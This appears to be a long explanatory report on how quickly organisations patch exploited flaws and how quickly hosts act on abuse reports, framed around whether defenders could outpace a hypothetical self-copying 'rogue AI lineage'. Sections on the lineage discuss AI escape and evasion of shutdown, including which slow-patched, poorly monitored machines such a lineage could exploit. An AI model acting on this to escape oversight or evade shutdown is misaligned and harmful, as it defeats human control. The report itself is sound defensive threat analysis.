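# How fast defenders patch, respond to abuse and take down infrastructure, compared with how fast rogue AI could adapt

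## What do figures such as "median time to patch" measure?

In computer security, a countermeasure is an action that takes away something an intruder needs to keep operating. For example, a company installs a patch, a hosting firm disconnects a server, or a court orders the seizure of a domain name. Security vendors, public agencies and academic researchers have timed many of these actions, and their results circulate as single numbers, such as the median number of days to patch or hours to disconnect a server. The meaning of such a number depends on when the researchers started and stopped the clock, and on how they treated cases that had not yet ended.

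### What an intruder needs, and who can take it away

Intruders get in by routes such as stolen passwords and software flaws. Flaws were the most common entry point in the breaches that the telecoms company Verizon analysed for the year to October 2025, at 31% of known cases, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The software's maker writes a patch to fix the flaw, but the organisation that runs the software has to install it on every affected machine. Installing it does not remove an intruder who has already got in.

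Once inside, the intruder needs machines to work from. Some are rented, and the hosting or cloud company can disconnect the customer. Others are used without their owners' knowledge, and the owners are responsible for cleaning them. A botnet is a set of compromised machines under one operator. Its command servers may be in several countries, so police and courts often help dismantle it. A takedown is the disabling of a server, domain or network by its provider, a court order or the police.

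Victims and compromised machines find the intruder's servers through domain names. The registrar that sold a name, or the registry that runs its ending (such as .com), can suspend it. The account holder can revoke credentials such as passwords and access keys, and a cloud provider that finds a leaked key may quarantine it, which restricts the key without cancelling it. If the intruder keeps money in cryptocurrency, the company that issues the token or the exchange that holds the balance can sometimes freeze it.

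No single office coordinates these defenders. An intruder who loses a server but keeps the credentials and the money can rent another server the same day.

### A rogue AI lineage

The speed of countermeasures matters more if the intruder is an AI system that can copy itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, described this danger in a 2024 threat model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, describes systems that copy themselves, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the outcome as a self-sustaining population of copies that runs without authorisation from any principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) and that no party can shut down everywhere.

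A *rogue AI lineage* is a line of AI copies, each set up by an earlier one, that runs without any person's authorisation or control. Whether anyone could shut the lineage down is an empirical question, so the definition leaves it open. The definition excludes self-copying programs that a criminal launches and still controls, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats as a separate threat. The same paper notes that AI agents have so far attempted to replicate in controlled evaluations, and warns that once copies spread on their own there is "no single off switch".

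A lineage would need machines, credentials and money much as a human intruder does, so it would face the same defenders. It is unclear whether they would be quick enough. A *countermeasure cycle* is the time from the start of harmful activity until a defender's action takes effect. An *adaptation cycle* is the time a lineage needs to notice that a countermeasure has hurt it, change something, and be running again. In the simplest case, a lineage runs in one place, loses it, and restarts elsewhere from a surviving backup. If the countermeasure cycle lasts *C* days and the adaptation cycle *A* days, the lineage is running for a share *C*/(*C* + *A*) of the time. That share is 91% if *C* is ten and *A* is one, and 9% if *C* is one and *A* is ten.

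Defenders' speed may matter most early on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers and networks that defenders can identify. After that, it may have spare copies in many places. Sceptics of this scenario argue that a rogue AI lineage would live on the fringes of society, spending its effort on avoiding shutdown while AI companies, with far more computing power, moved ahead of it. They may be right, but how much effort it would take to avoid shutdown depends largely on how often and how quickly defenders act.

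### The five steps of a countermeasure cycle

Every countermeasure cycle follows the same steps. Harmful activity starts, and someone notices it, perhaps a victim or a security company. Someone then works out who is responsible for the machine, domain name or account and tells them. For a hosting company or registrar, this message is an abuse report, a notice that a customer's server, domain or account is being used to do harm. The responsible party decides whether to act, which may mean checking the evidence or asking a lawyer. Then the action takes effect.

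Suppose a rented server begins attacking other machines on 1 March. A victim notices on the 9th, needs two days to find out which company hosts the server, and sends an abuse report on the 11th. The company decides on the 12th and disconnects the server that afternoon. The countermeasure cycle lasted eleven days, and a lineage on that server could have worked throughout. The hosting company can truthfully report a response time of one day, and a researcher who sends test complaints and waits for an answer would also record one day. Both figures are correct, but neither includes the ten days before the abuse report.

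Incident-response frameworks divide the work in a similar way. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, containment, threat neutralisation and recovery, and maps them onto the lifecycle that the US standards body NIST uses for ordinary security incidents. He leaves detection and verification out of his analysis, although he acknowledges that some incidents could move too fast for human decision-making. He also explains that an incident may not end when a defensive action takes effect, because defenders who lift containment before removing the threat are back where they began. Studies of takedowns therefore also measure a *rebound interval*, the time until the same operation is active again or, on a stricter definition, back at its former level.

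The usual measure of patching speed is mean time to remediate. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* points out that it misses whatever happened before the first repair ticket. Qualys sells vulnerability-management software and argues throughout for automated patching, so its conclusions call for some caution, but this observation holds regardless. For example, working attacks on a 2023 flaw in WinRAR, a program for compressing files, were in circulation 110 days before the flaw became public. Organisations took an average of 137 days after disclosure to repair it, or 247 days counting from the first attacks.

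Qualys measures patching time from two starting points, using the same records. One is the date when the US agency CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which can be days, weeks or months after the first attack. The other is detection, when a scanner first finds the flaw on a particular machine. Qualys notes that the responsible owner may not look at the scanner result until later. The time from detection therefore combines the hand-over, the decision and the repair in one number. Neither measure includes the time when attackers were active and nobody had noticed.

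### Median, mean and the cases that never ended

The other difficulty is statistical. Ten servers have the same flaw, and an observer watches them for 30 days. The owners patch six of them, on days 2, 3, 5, 9, 14 and 21. The other four are still unpatched when the observer stops.

The simplest method uses only the six completed repairs. Their median, the value with as many cases below it as above, is 7 days, midway between day 5 and day 9. Their mean, the sum divided by the number of cases, is 54 divided by 6, or 9 days. The mean is higher because of the one slow repair on day 21. In real data the gap can be much larger. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a widely used Java framework, Qualys found a median of 49 days and a mean of 266.

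Both results describe only the servers that someone patched. The other four are *censored cases*, meaning that they were still open when observation stopped, so their full duration is unknown. The observer does know that each lasted at least 30 days. Medical statisticians had the same problem with patients who were still alive when a trial ended, and they solved it with the *survival curve*, which shows the share of cases still open after each length of time. The primer *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* stresses that "survival" can refer to any event, provided that the researcher fixes a baseline date and knows which cases are censored.

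The standard way to draw the curve is the Kaplan–Meier method. As the medical tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* sets it out, the curve starts at 1 and drops only when an event occurs. At each event the new value is

*S*(*t*ⱼ) = *S*(*t*ⱼ₋₁) × (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ)

where *d*ⱼ is the number of events at that time and *n*ⱼ the number of cases still under observation just before it. On day 2 one server out of ten receives its patch, so the curve falls to 9/10. On day 3 it is one out of nine, which gives 9/10 × 8/9, or 80%. When every open case stays in view to the end, as here, the result is simply the share of servers still open. The method earns its keep when cases drop out early. If one of the four unpatched servers had vanished from the observer's view on day 10, it would count as open up to that day and leave the calculation afterwards. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect.

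| Day of patch | Share open, no server lost from view | Share open, one server lost on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 9 | 60% | 60% |
| 14 | 50% | 48% |
| 21 | 40% | 36% |

The median is the point at which the curve reaches 50%. For the ten servers that is day 14, twice the figure for the six that were patched. The curve then stays at exactly 50% until the next repair on day 21. GraphPad's *Median survival time*, a guide to a common statistics program, calls the median "not clearly defined" in such a case. R Documentation's *quantile.survfit*, for the statistical language R, takes the middle of the flat stretch, which would give 17.5 days. This section uses day 14, the first day by which half of the servers had been patched.

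Nobody can yet compute a mean for all ten, because four servers are still open on day 30. The mean will be 29.4 days if the owners patch those four on day 60, and 151.4 if they wait a full year. Counting each open server as 30 days gives a lower limit of 17.4. That limit is still useful, since it corresponds to 174 server-days of exposure within the month. Qualys calls this quantity "Risk Mass" and notes that it equals the area under the survival curve multiplied by the number of machines. The median stays at 14 days whatever happens to the last four servers.

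This robustness is useful in statistics but a weakness here, because an intruder scanning for a way in does not need the typical server and can use any one of the four. A rogue AI lineage would therefore find its openings at the lower end of the curve, which no median describes.

### What this does to real figures

Some published statistics do leave out the unfinished cases. Tenable, another vendor of vulnerability scanners, excluded flaws that were never remediated from an analysis of how long flaws live, saying they can skew the results. Its figure is the equivalent of the 7 days. Verizon instead used survival curves in its 2026 breach report. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, explains that it adopted them to follow each flaw through its whole life, whereas most measures take a snapshot of closures at the end of the year.

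The Qualys data behind those curves give different repair times depending on how they are measured. Among flaws in the KEV catalogue that organisations eventually repaired in the cycle ending in October 2025, the median time to repair was 9 days from detection on the machine and 13 days from CISA's listing. The corresponding means were 23.6 and 36.5 days. Of all cases, repaired or not, 35% were still open 28 days after the listing.

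Compared with the year before, the mean time from detection to repair fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days, but the share of cases still open at day 28 rose from 27% to 35%. Qualys concludes that organisations worked faster on each repair but that the volume of flaws overwhelmed them. That is plausible, but part of the fall could also come from slow cases missing from the mean, which counts only completed repairs. About 9% of cases were still open at the end of the later cycle, against under 4% in the earlier one.

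Verizon's own headline median is much higher, at 43 days, up from 32 the year before, across more than 13,000 organisations. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, wrongly calls both figures a "mean". Verizon and Qualys probably use different units. Qualys counts one flaw on one machine, whereas CyberScoop quotes Verizon as timing a flaw until it is "fully patched", which suggests repair everywhere in an organisation. By that definition, if the ten servers belonged to one company, it made its first repair on day 2 but had not fully patched the flaw by day 30.

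CyberScoop also reports that organisations fully remediated only 26% of the critical flaws in CISA's catalogue. If that percentage and the 43-day median refer to the same flaws, the survival curve never fell to 50%, and by GraphPad's rule the median for the whole set is undefined. The 43 days would then describe only the 26% that were fixed.

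## How long do organisations take to patch flaws that are under attack?

Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were already using, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before.

All the flaws in Verizon's figures come from CISA's KEV catalogue, which in February 2026 held 1,517 of the 315,354 software flaws published by then, or about 0.5%, by Qualys' count. Bitsight (2024), a company that rates organisations' security from the outside, notes in its study of the catalogue that CISA wants organisations to fix these flaws before any others. Verizon's figures therefore cover only flaws for which organisations had the clearest available warning.

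The 2026 edition covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, according to Verizon's web page, though the introduction to the executive summary gives the range as October 2024 to November 2025. Either way, the data end before 2026, when Verizon saw early signs that AI was helping people find flaws and turn them into attacks.

Qualys supplied repair records from more than 10,000 organisations, so Verizon's sample of over 13,000 probably consists largely of organisations that pay for a vulnerability scanner. Those without one are likely to patch more slowly, and flaws on machines that nobody scans are not counted. Both omissions would make the published figures look better than the true figures for organisations as a whole.

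### Nine days for a machine, 43 for an organisation

Qualys' median of nine days, unchanged from the year before, is much shorter than Verizon's. Verizon also counts from detection, according to the passage CyberScoop quotes, so the starting point does not explain the difference. Qualys leaves unrepaired cases out of its median, but they were only about 9% of the total. Including them would move the median from day 9 to roughly day 11, if repairs after day 9 continued at about the pace of the preceding days.

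That leaves the unit of measurement, which is an instance (one flaw on one machine) for Qualys and apparently a whole organisation for Verizon. Suppose a company has ten machines with the same flaw, and each has an even chance of repair within nine days. If the repairs are independent, the chance that all ten are finished by day 9 is one in 1,024. The company's time is that of its slowest machine, so it tends to lengthen as the company grows. Real companies do better than this because an administrator can update hundreds of laptops with one command, but a single forgotten server still leaves the flaw unfixed.

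By the same reasoning, organisations could repair 91% of instances but fully repair only 26% of flaws. If each of ten machines independently has a 91% chance of eventual repair, all ten get repaired in 39% of cases. With fourteen machines, the figure is 27%. This is only an illustration and proves nothing about the companies in Verizon's sample.

An attacker targeting one particular company needs only one unpatched machine there, so Verizon's measure is the better guide to that company's risk. A rogue AI lineage looking for somewhere to run might not care whose computer it used. In that case, the total number of unpatched machines matters, and only the Qualys data come close to measuring it.

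### Four years of survival curves

Qualys has tracked KEV flaws through four annual cycles. Its records grew from 68.7 million instances in the first cycle to 527.3 million in the fourth, mostly because each organisation had more instances. The table gives the percentage of instances still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw. The day 0 figures, calculated from Qualys' counts, are below 100% because some organisations had patched before the listing.

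| Cycle | Instances (millions) | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 28 | Day 91 | Day 182 | Day 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 61.5 | 44.6 | 32.4 | 25.8 | 18.0 |
| 2023 | 120.8 | 91.6 | 70.7 | 34.8 | 19.4 | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 295.8 | 80.4 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 527.3 | 85.8 | 68.1 | 35.0 | 20.6 | 13.4 | 9.0 |

Qualys advises caution with the 2022 row because the catalogue was new to organisations then. Of the other three years, 2024 was the best. The results for 2025 were about as bad as those for 2023 for the first three months and worse after that. On day 28 of the 2025 cycle, 184 million instances of these flaws were open, six times as many as in 2022. The number of affected machines is smaller, because one machine can have several flaws.

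Part of the decline between 2024 and 2025 happened before CISA listed the flaws. The share open on day 7 rose by 8.1 percentage points, but 5.4 of those points were already present on day 0. Organisations had patched 12.1% of instances before the listing, compared with 16.6% in the previous cycle. Qualys blames the growing volume and notes that the number of early repairs rose by 30%. However, if CISA listed flaws sooner after disclosure than in the previous cycle, organisations had less time to patch in advance, and the early share would have fallen even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The published counts cannot separate these explanations.

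The rest of the decline came after the listing. In the first week, organisations repaired 21% of the instances open on day 0, down from 25% the year before.

The 9% still open after a year is an uncertain figure, because many flaws in the 2025 cycle had not been listed for a full year when observation stopped. Qualys acknowledges this and expects it to make the tail look slightly better than it is. Qualys also says the tail has "hardened", because the 2025 curve fell by only 0.7 points between day 280 and day 364, and concludes that normal procedures will never repair the remaining 47 million instances.

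Its own totals suggest the opposite. It counts 47.3 million instances as open on day 364 and 47.1 million as open at the end of observation. The near match means the curve treats almost every instance still open at the end as having been open for the full year, even when CISA had listed the flaw only months before. Some of those would have closed with more time. In the 2024 cycle, for example, 4.4 million instances closed after day 364. So 9% is better treated as an upper limit for these instances, and part of the flatness is probably an artefact. The day-28 figures are much more reliable, since almost every flaw had been listed for that long.

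*The Broken Physics of Remediation* also gives two different curves for 2025. In the main text, 63% of cases are still open after a week and 12% after 90 days. In the appendix, which Qualys added after Verizon's report came out, the figures are 68% and 21%. Removing the never-repaired cases from the appendix gives 65% and 13%, so the main text probably covers only completed repairs. The appendix is the better source for how many machines an intruder would find open.

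Older measurements are hard to compare with these. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* reports that Bitsight found a median of 174 days to fix KEV flaws in 2023 and 621 days to fix all others. Just over a third of organisations had at least one KEV flaw that year, and a tenth of those had more than ten. Bitsight observes organisations from outside, whereas Qualys scans its own customers' machines, so the drop from 174 days to 43 is not evidence that patching became four times faster. Bitsight's own figures do show that organisations fixed KEV flaws much sooner than other flaws.

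### Firewalls, VPN gateways and other edge devices

Patching speed varies more between kinds of equipment than between years. Qualys examined 52 flaws and found that median patching times for those on laptops and other endpoints (the machines people use directly) were consistently under 14 days, even for flaws that required more than 12 million repairs. Companies have tools that update these machines automatically.

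Network and server equipment was the slowest to patch. The median was 232 days for a flaw in IOS XE, the software on many Cisco routers and switches, and 231 days for one that let attackers past the login on equipment from F5, which manages traffic to web applications. A flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, had a median of 530 days. Qualys attributes the delays to manual updates, limits on downtime and rules that allow system changes only during set periods. Downtime is more disruptive for this equipment than for a laptop because restarting a central router can cut off an office.

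The most exposed equipment is at the edge of a company's network, where the internet can reach it, and includes firewalls and the VPN gateways that remote staff connect through. Qualys places the Cisco and F5 flaws in a separate "infrastructure" category, although the affected equipment is often reachable from outside. Attackers were already using the Cisco flaw 30 days before disclosure, and they began using the F5 flaw four days after disclosure. They had used most of the flaws in Qualys's edge-device category before disclosure.

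Edge devices are also hard to monitor, which patching figures do not show. They usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, and they have little storage for evidence. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that runs in the memory of network appliances and routinely survives both restarts and standard clean-up. Intruders who used it went undiscovered for nearly 400 days, compared with a median of 14 days across all the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM they could no longer see how the intruder had entered.

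An intrusion on one of these devices may continue long after the device is patched. A firewall has far too little computing power to run a large AI model, so a rogue AI lineage would value it as a way into a network with more powerful machines. Firewalls would serve this purpose well if the lineage had the skill to use them, because defenders patch them late and have trouble detecting intruders on them.

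### CISA's deadlines

In the US, CISA sets patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies through binding operational directives, and it changed the main ones in 2026. Under the earlier rules, agencies had 15 days to patch flaws on systems reachable from the internet and about two weeks for anything in the KEV catalogue, according to Automox, which sells patching software. They had to report their progress, but according to SecurityWeek they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

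On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued directive 26-04, which replaces both rules. It requires faster repair of the most dangerous flaws and lets agencies put off the others. The deadline depends on four criteria: whether the machine is exposed, whether there is evidence of attacks, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Tenable (2026) counts 16 tiers in the resulting table, one for each combination of criteria. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four.

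CyberScoop reports that agencies must also carry out a "forensic triage" of the affected systems to see whether an intruder has already used the flaw. This may matter more for removing intruders than the shorter deadline does, because a patch does not remove anyone who is already inside.

Automox reports that CISA justified the change partly by the prospect that attackers using AI will exploit flaws sooner after a patch is released. The new deadline is much shorter than the time organisations usually take. In Qualys' 2025 data, 68% of KEV instances were still open a week after listing, and 60% a week after detection. Those figures cover KEV flaws of every kind and mostly private companies, which the directive does not bind. In 2023, Bitsight found that more than 60% of KEV repairs missed even the old deadlines.

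### How soon attackers arrive

Whether nine days or 43 is slow depends on when attacks begin. Mandiant measures this as the mean time to exploit, the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack. Its figure was 63 days for 2018 and minus 1 for 2024, the latter from an analysis of 112 exploited flaws that Qualys cites. Kutscher gives an estimate of minus 7 for 2025, which means the first known attack came on average a week before the patch.

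Defenders still have time to patch some flaws, because the average time from patch to first attack combines flaws that attackers used before a patch existed with flaws they used only afterwards. If attackers first use five flaws 30 days before the patch and five others 16 days after it, the mean is minus 7 days, although none of the ten was first used seven days before its patch. Patching could not have stopped the earliest attacks on the first five, so defenders would have needed another protection, such as detecting intruders or keeping vulnerable machines off the internet. For the other five they had 16 days, and a company that patched half of its machines within nine days would have protected at least that half. If it had taken the average to mean that patching was futile, it would have left those machines exposed too.

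A few extreme cases can also move the mean a long way. Attackers were using one flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, 182 days before its disclosure. In a set of 112 flaws, one such case lowers the mean by 1.6 days, so four would be enough to take it from minus 1 to minus 7 days. A median, or the share of flaws attacked before a patch, would not have this problem.

Of the 52 flaws Qualys examined, attackers used 26 before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. Qualys measures from disclosure rather than from the patch. It chose flaws with a complete record of attacks, so they are not a random sample, and it accepts that they may be unusually prominent.

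One of Qualys's main claims, based on the same data, is that the average organisation patched more slowly than attackers struck in 88% of cases, or 46 of the 52 flaws. But in 29 of those 46 cases the organisation could not have been faster, because attacks had begun by the day of disclosure, when the count of patching time starts. The other 23 flaws are more informative because defenders had a chance to patch first. The average organisation was slower than attackers on 17 of them and faster on six.

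For some of those 17 flaws, organisations patched long after the attacks began. Attackers took 71 days to start using a flaw in WebLogic, an Oracle program for running business applications. Organisations took 242 days on average to patch it, and even the median was 125 days. Attackers started using a flaw in the UnRAR archive tool after 70 days, and organisations took 178 days on average to patch it. Faster patching would clearly have helped with such flaws.

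Judging patching speed by the first attack anywhere in the world is a severe standard, however, because early attackers often have few targets. Qualys' account of Follina, a 2022 flaw that a specially made Word document could trigger, shows the usual progression. Groups linked to China used it against selected victims, including Tibetan organisations, about a month before disclosure. Russian military intelligence then used it against more than 500 targets in Ukraine. Ordinary criminals and ransomware groups came last. A typical company outside these early target groups had more time to patch than the date of the first attack implies.

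The average organisation in Qualys' Follina data had about 400 vulnerable machines. After a week 79% were still unpatched, after two weeks 57%, and after a year about 15 machines were left. Multiplying machines by days gives an exposure of roughly 33,000 machine-days. Of this, 36% came before disclosure, 19% in the first 23 days afterwards and 44% later still. Even instant patching at disclosure would therefore have left more than a third of the exposure. Defenders could have reduced the rest by patching faster, and most of it came from the machines they patched last.

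This calculation counts every day as equally dangerous, but for most companies the later days were probably worse, because many more groups had the exploit by then. A rogue AI lineage that relied on published flaws would resemble those later groups, because it would not need to be the first to use a flaw. If it could find new flaws itself, fast patching would offer no protection until someone noticed the attacks.

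Once intruders have broken in, they can move much faster than any patching schedule. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. According to Kutscher, the median time before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. He adds that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI became the direct cause of breaches, so criminals reached this speed mainly by better preparation.

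### Has patching reached a human limit?

Verizon's researchers suggest that organisations may be close to the fastest patching their procedures allow. They base this on the finding that organisations at their best fix only 30–40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. runZero (2026), another security vendor, quotes them saying the data "might be an initial measurement" of a "speed of light" for remediation. Qualys goes further, comparing the first-week share to a physical constraint on human-driven repair and concluding that only automated patching can change it. Qualys sells automated patching, so its claim needs checking against its own figures.

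The share of instances still open seven days after detection barely changed over four successive cycles (62%, 64%, 58% and 60%), despite new tools and pressure from regulators. This is the best evidence for a limit on how fast organisations can patch, since a hard limit would produce the same pattern.

A steady seven-day repair rate could also come from habit. If a company installs patches once a month, on a date unrelated to when its scanner finds a flaw, it will each year repair about a quarter of its instances within seven days, even if nothing prevents it from patching every day. Qualys lists change windows and approval rules among the causes, and managers chose these. They usually have good reasons, since a faulty update can do more damage than a flaw that nobody attacks, but they can change the rules.

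The number of instances rose nearly eightfold, and the number repaired in the first week rose about eightfold too, from 26 million to 210 million. Staff were therefore not limited to a fixed number of repairs a week, and the growth in workload doesn't show that they have run out of capacity. One decision can update thousands of machines, and the number of decisions grew much less. CyberScoop reports that the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. That is little more than one a month, though staff also have to deal with the far larger number of flaws outside the catalogue.

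Organisations show signs of strain later in the patching process. Between the last two cycles, the share of instances they eventually closed fell from 96.4% to 91.1%, and the share still open at day 28 rose. Recent flaws have been observed for less time, which explains some of the fall in closures but not the rise at day 28. That rise fits Qualys' account of teams with more work than they can finish.

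Qualys's claim that automation helps is well supported. Its median patching times for laptops and other endpoints come from machines with automatic patching, and they are a small fraction of those for routers and servers. But this also shows that patching has no single speed limit, and that patching software would remove only some of the causes of delay in the slowest cases, because somebody still has to accept the risk of interrupting a central system.

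Verizon also found slow repairs of weaknesses in cloud accounts at the outside companies that organisations rely on for services and software. These companies took about a month to resolve half of the cases in which a cloud account lacked multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, and only 23% of them resolved every case. For weak passwords and badly set permissions, resolving half took almost eight months. None of these problems requires a vendor's patch, so testing and installing patches cannot explain the delays. More likely, nobody was clearly responsible, or those responsible had other priorities.

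Verizon draws a milder conclusion than Qualys. Its executive summary recommends "Refinement, not revolution", and its researchers, in a passage quoted by runZero, say that choosing the right flaws to patch is the key strategy. Defenders can be selective because, of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, Qualys found that only 357 (0.74%) were remotely exploitable, in active use by attackers and accompanied by working attack code.

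CISA's new directive applies this idea to the federal government by setting a three-day deadline for a few flaws and allowing more time for the rest. It could also test the supposed limit. If agencies regularly meet the three-day deadline with their present staff, the 30–40% figure will look like a consequence of how organisations set priorities. Missed deadlines will be harder to interpret, because an agency might be short of money or willing to accept the risk of delay, and neither would show a limit on how fast people can patch.

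## How quickly do hosting and cloud providers act on abuse reports?

When patching comes too late, the machine's owner or the hosting company has to remove the intruder. The most detailed public data on how quickly hosting companies act are from 2018 and 2019, when malware sites stayed online for an average of three to eight days after being reported. Newer data include the number of malicious servers at each company but not how long they stay online.

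### What happens to a report

The timings come from URLhaus, a project run by the Swiss group abuse.ch that collects web addresses spreading malware and sends abuse reports to the networks hosting them. Many reports bounced when automatic reporting began in June 2018. *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018), by abuse.ch, lists the causes. Some networks had registered an abuse address that did not exist or had let the mailbox fill up. Others had spam filters that rejected the reports because they contained malicious web addresses. Some support systems accepted mail only from known customers, and some hosts asked the sender to click a confirmation link or fill in a web form, which an automatic sender cannot do.

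Staff who receive a report have to check it and work out whether the customer is the attacker or a victim. Someone who rented a server to attack others has little claim to a warning, which would give them time to move. But suspending a small firm's website because a criminal has hijacked it takes the firm's business offline, so hosts have good reason to write to the firm first. Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, worked with two large hosts in Germany, IONOS and GoDaddy, and found that one of them routinely announces a date on which it will suspend a hijacked site.

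The law sets few deadlines for acting on abuse reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to offer an electronic way of reporting illegal content, to confirm receipt "without undue delay" and to decide in a timely and diligent manner. A host that restricts a customer must give reasons, and a host that knows of illegal content and does not act "expeditiously" can lose its protection from liability. The act sets no deadline in hours for these duties. Hosts in the EU have one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, and platforms in the US have 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, but neither rule covers a server that controls a botnet. Hosting contracts usually let the company suspend a customer who breaks its rules, but they do not commit it to acting on an outsider's report by a certain time.

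The Digital Services Act also requires all but the smaller hosts to publish the median time they take to act on notices. That median covers every kind of illegal content, so it is a poor measure of how quickly hosts act on malware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not appear to publish a separate figure for how long they take to disconnect a malicious server after it is reported.

### Three days in October, eight in January

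URLhaus measured the time between sending a complaint and the reported content going offline. By the end of September 2018, the mean over 38,924 reports was 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes. Of the 600 or more hosting companies it had notified, 104 took less than six hours on average and 13 took less than an hour. abuse.ch asks hosts to react within 24 hours.

The ranking of companies is less informative than it looks because many entries are based on very few cases. The three fastest companies and the slowest, which took almost 20 days, had each removed only one site.

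Unfinished cases distort the averages more seriously. abuse.ch averaged only the sites that had gone offline, which left out sites that were still up after more than three months. Critical Case, an Italian host, had an average takedown time of 21 hours and 58 minutes in October 2018, with 151 malware sites still online. In January 2019 abuse.ch (2019) listed the same average and number of live sites. Either the entry was out of date or the host had removed nothing in between, in which case its average stayed under a day even though it had stopped acting on reports.

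The table shows some of the networks with the most live malware sites on both dates. It counts a month as 30 days.

| Network | Live sites, Oct 2018 | Mean days to removal | Live sites, Jan 2019 | Mean days to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 295 | 3.6 | 307 | 6.5 |
| Critical Case | 151 | 0.9 | 151 | 0.9 |
| Cloudflare | 117 | 2.0 | 67 | 13.3 |
| OVH | 112 | 2.3 | 104 | 5.9 |
| Chinanet | 108 | 1.4 | 256 | 40 |
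| Alibaba | 85 | 1.6 | 66 | 32 |
| Unified Layer | 77 | 1.2 | 127 | 2.5 |
| China Unicom | 71 | 2.3 | 163 | 53 |

Across all networks, the mean rose from 3.1 to 8.4 days. Some of that rise is probably an artefact, because abuse.ch had been measuring for only about two months at the first date, and a site that takes 40 days to remove cannot enter the average before day 40. The mean would have climbed as the slow cases finished, even if every company had worked at a constant speed. Chinanet may also have become slower, since its live sites more than doubled, but the published averages cannot separate the two effects. Later figures might have made that possible, but abuse.ch's *Statistics* page for URLhaus currently shows only a notice that they are unavailable.

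Many of these sites were hacked websites that spread Emotet, a Trojan that criminals sent out in almost daily waves of spam. Removal time was measured until the malware disappeared, whether the host had suspended the site or its owner had cleaned it. The averages therefore depend on how quickly thousands of website owners acted, as well as the hosts' abuse desks. A host dealing with a rented server does not need to wait for an owner, and could be faster.

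Measured removal times depend on when the measurement starts. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) measures from when an address appears on a blocklist, whether or not anyone has told the host. Its system checked each address eight times in the first 48 hours and then once a week, so its estimate of when a site was removed could be off by several days if the removal happened on the third day. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of malicious domain names, reduces that error by checking every 12 hours after the second day.

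Malicious files on large storage services can last much longer than any of these sites. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) is a 13-month study of PDF files that lure readers into clicking on harmful links. The files stayed up for an average of six months on object storage, a type of cloud service that stores files and gives each one its own web address. A single PDF attracts less attention than a server attacking other machines, so six months is probably a poor guide to how long an intruder's server would last.

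Package registries such as npm and PyPI, which host ready-made code for programmers to download, can delete a malicious package without waiting for a customer to act. Deletion does not remove the package from computers that have already installed it, so a delay before the first report does more damage than it would on an ordinary website.

### Command servers in 2025 and 2026

Spamhaus, which compiles blocklists of malicious addresses, publishes half-yearly counts of botnet command servers on each network. It treats the number of newly observed servers as a sign of how well a company vets new customers, and it uses the number still live to identify companies that do not deal with complaints promptly.

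Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul - Dec 2025* found that the number of live servers had fallen at most of the large networks, including by 76% at Huawei, 54% at Tencent, 46% at Alibaba, 43% at Amazon and 41% at Google. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, a post on Spamhaus' blog, takes this as a sign of better abuse handling. The figures for new servers support this interpretation for Alibaba and Tencent, where new servers rose by 16% and 14% while live ones fell by about half.

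These counts also allow a rough estimate of how long command servers stay up. If the number of live servers is steady, it equals the number of new servers per day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts. Amazon had about three new command servers a day in late 2025 and 42 live ones, which implies an average lifetime of about 14 days. The table applies this method to several networks, also using figures from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan - Jun 2026*. Each cell gives new servers, live servers and the implied average lifetime.

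| Network | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 539 / 135 / 45 days | 1,428 / 175 / 23 days | 1,017 / 77 / 14 days |
| Alibaba | 1,291 / 277 / 39 days | 1,502 / 150 / 18 days | 588 / 71 / 22 days |
| Tencent | 774 / 213 / 50 days | 879 / 97 / 20 days | 302 / 35 / 21 days |
| Amazon | 502 / 74 / 27 days | 543 / 42 / 14 days | 335 / 41 / 22 days |
| Microsoft | 222 / 36 / 29 days | 261 / 27 / 19 days | 172 / 25 / 26 days |
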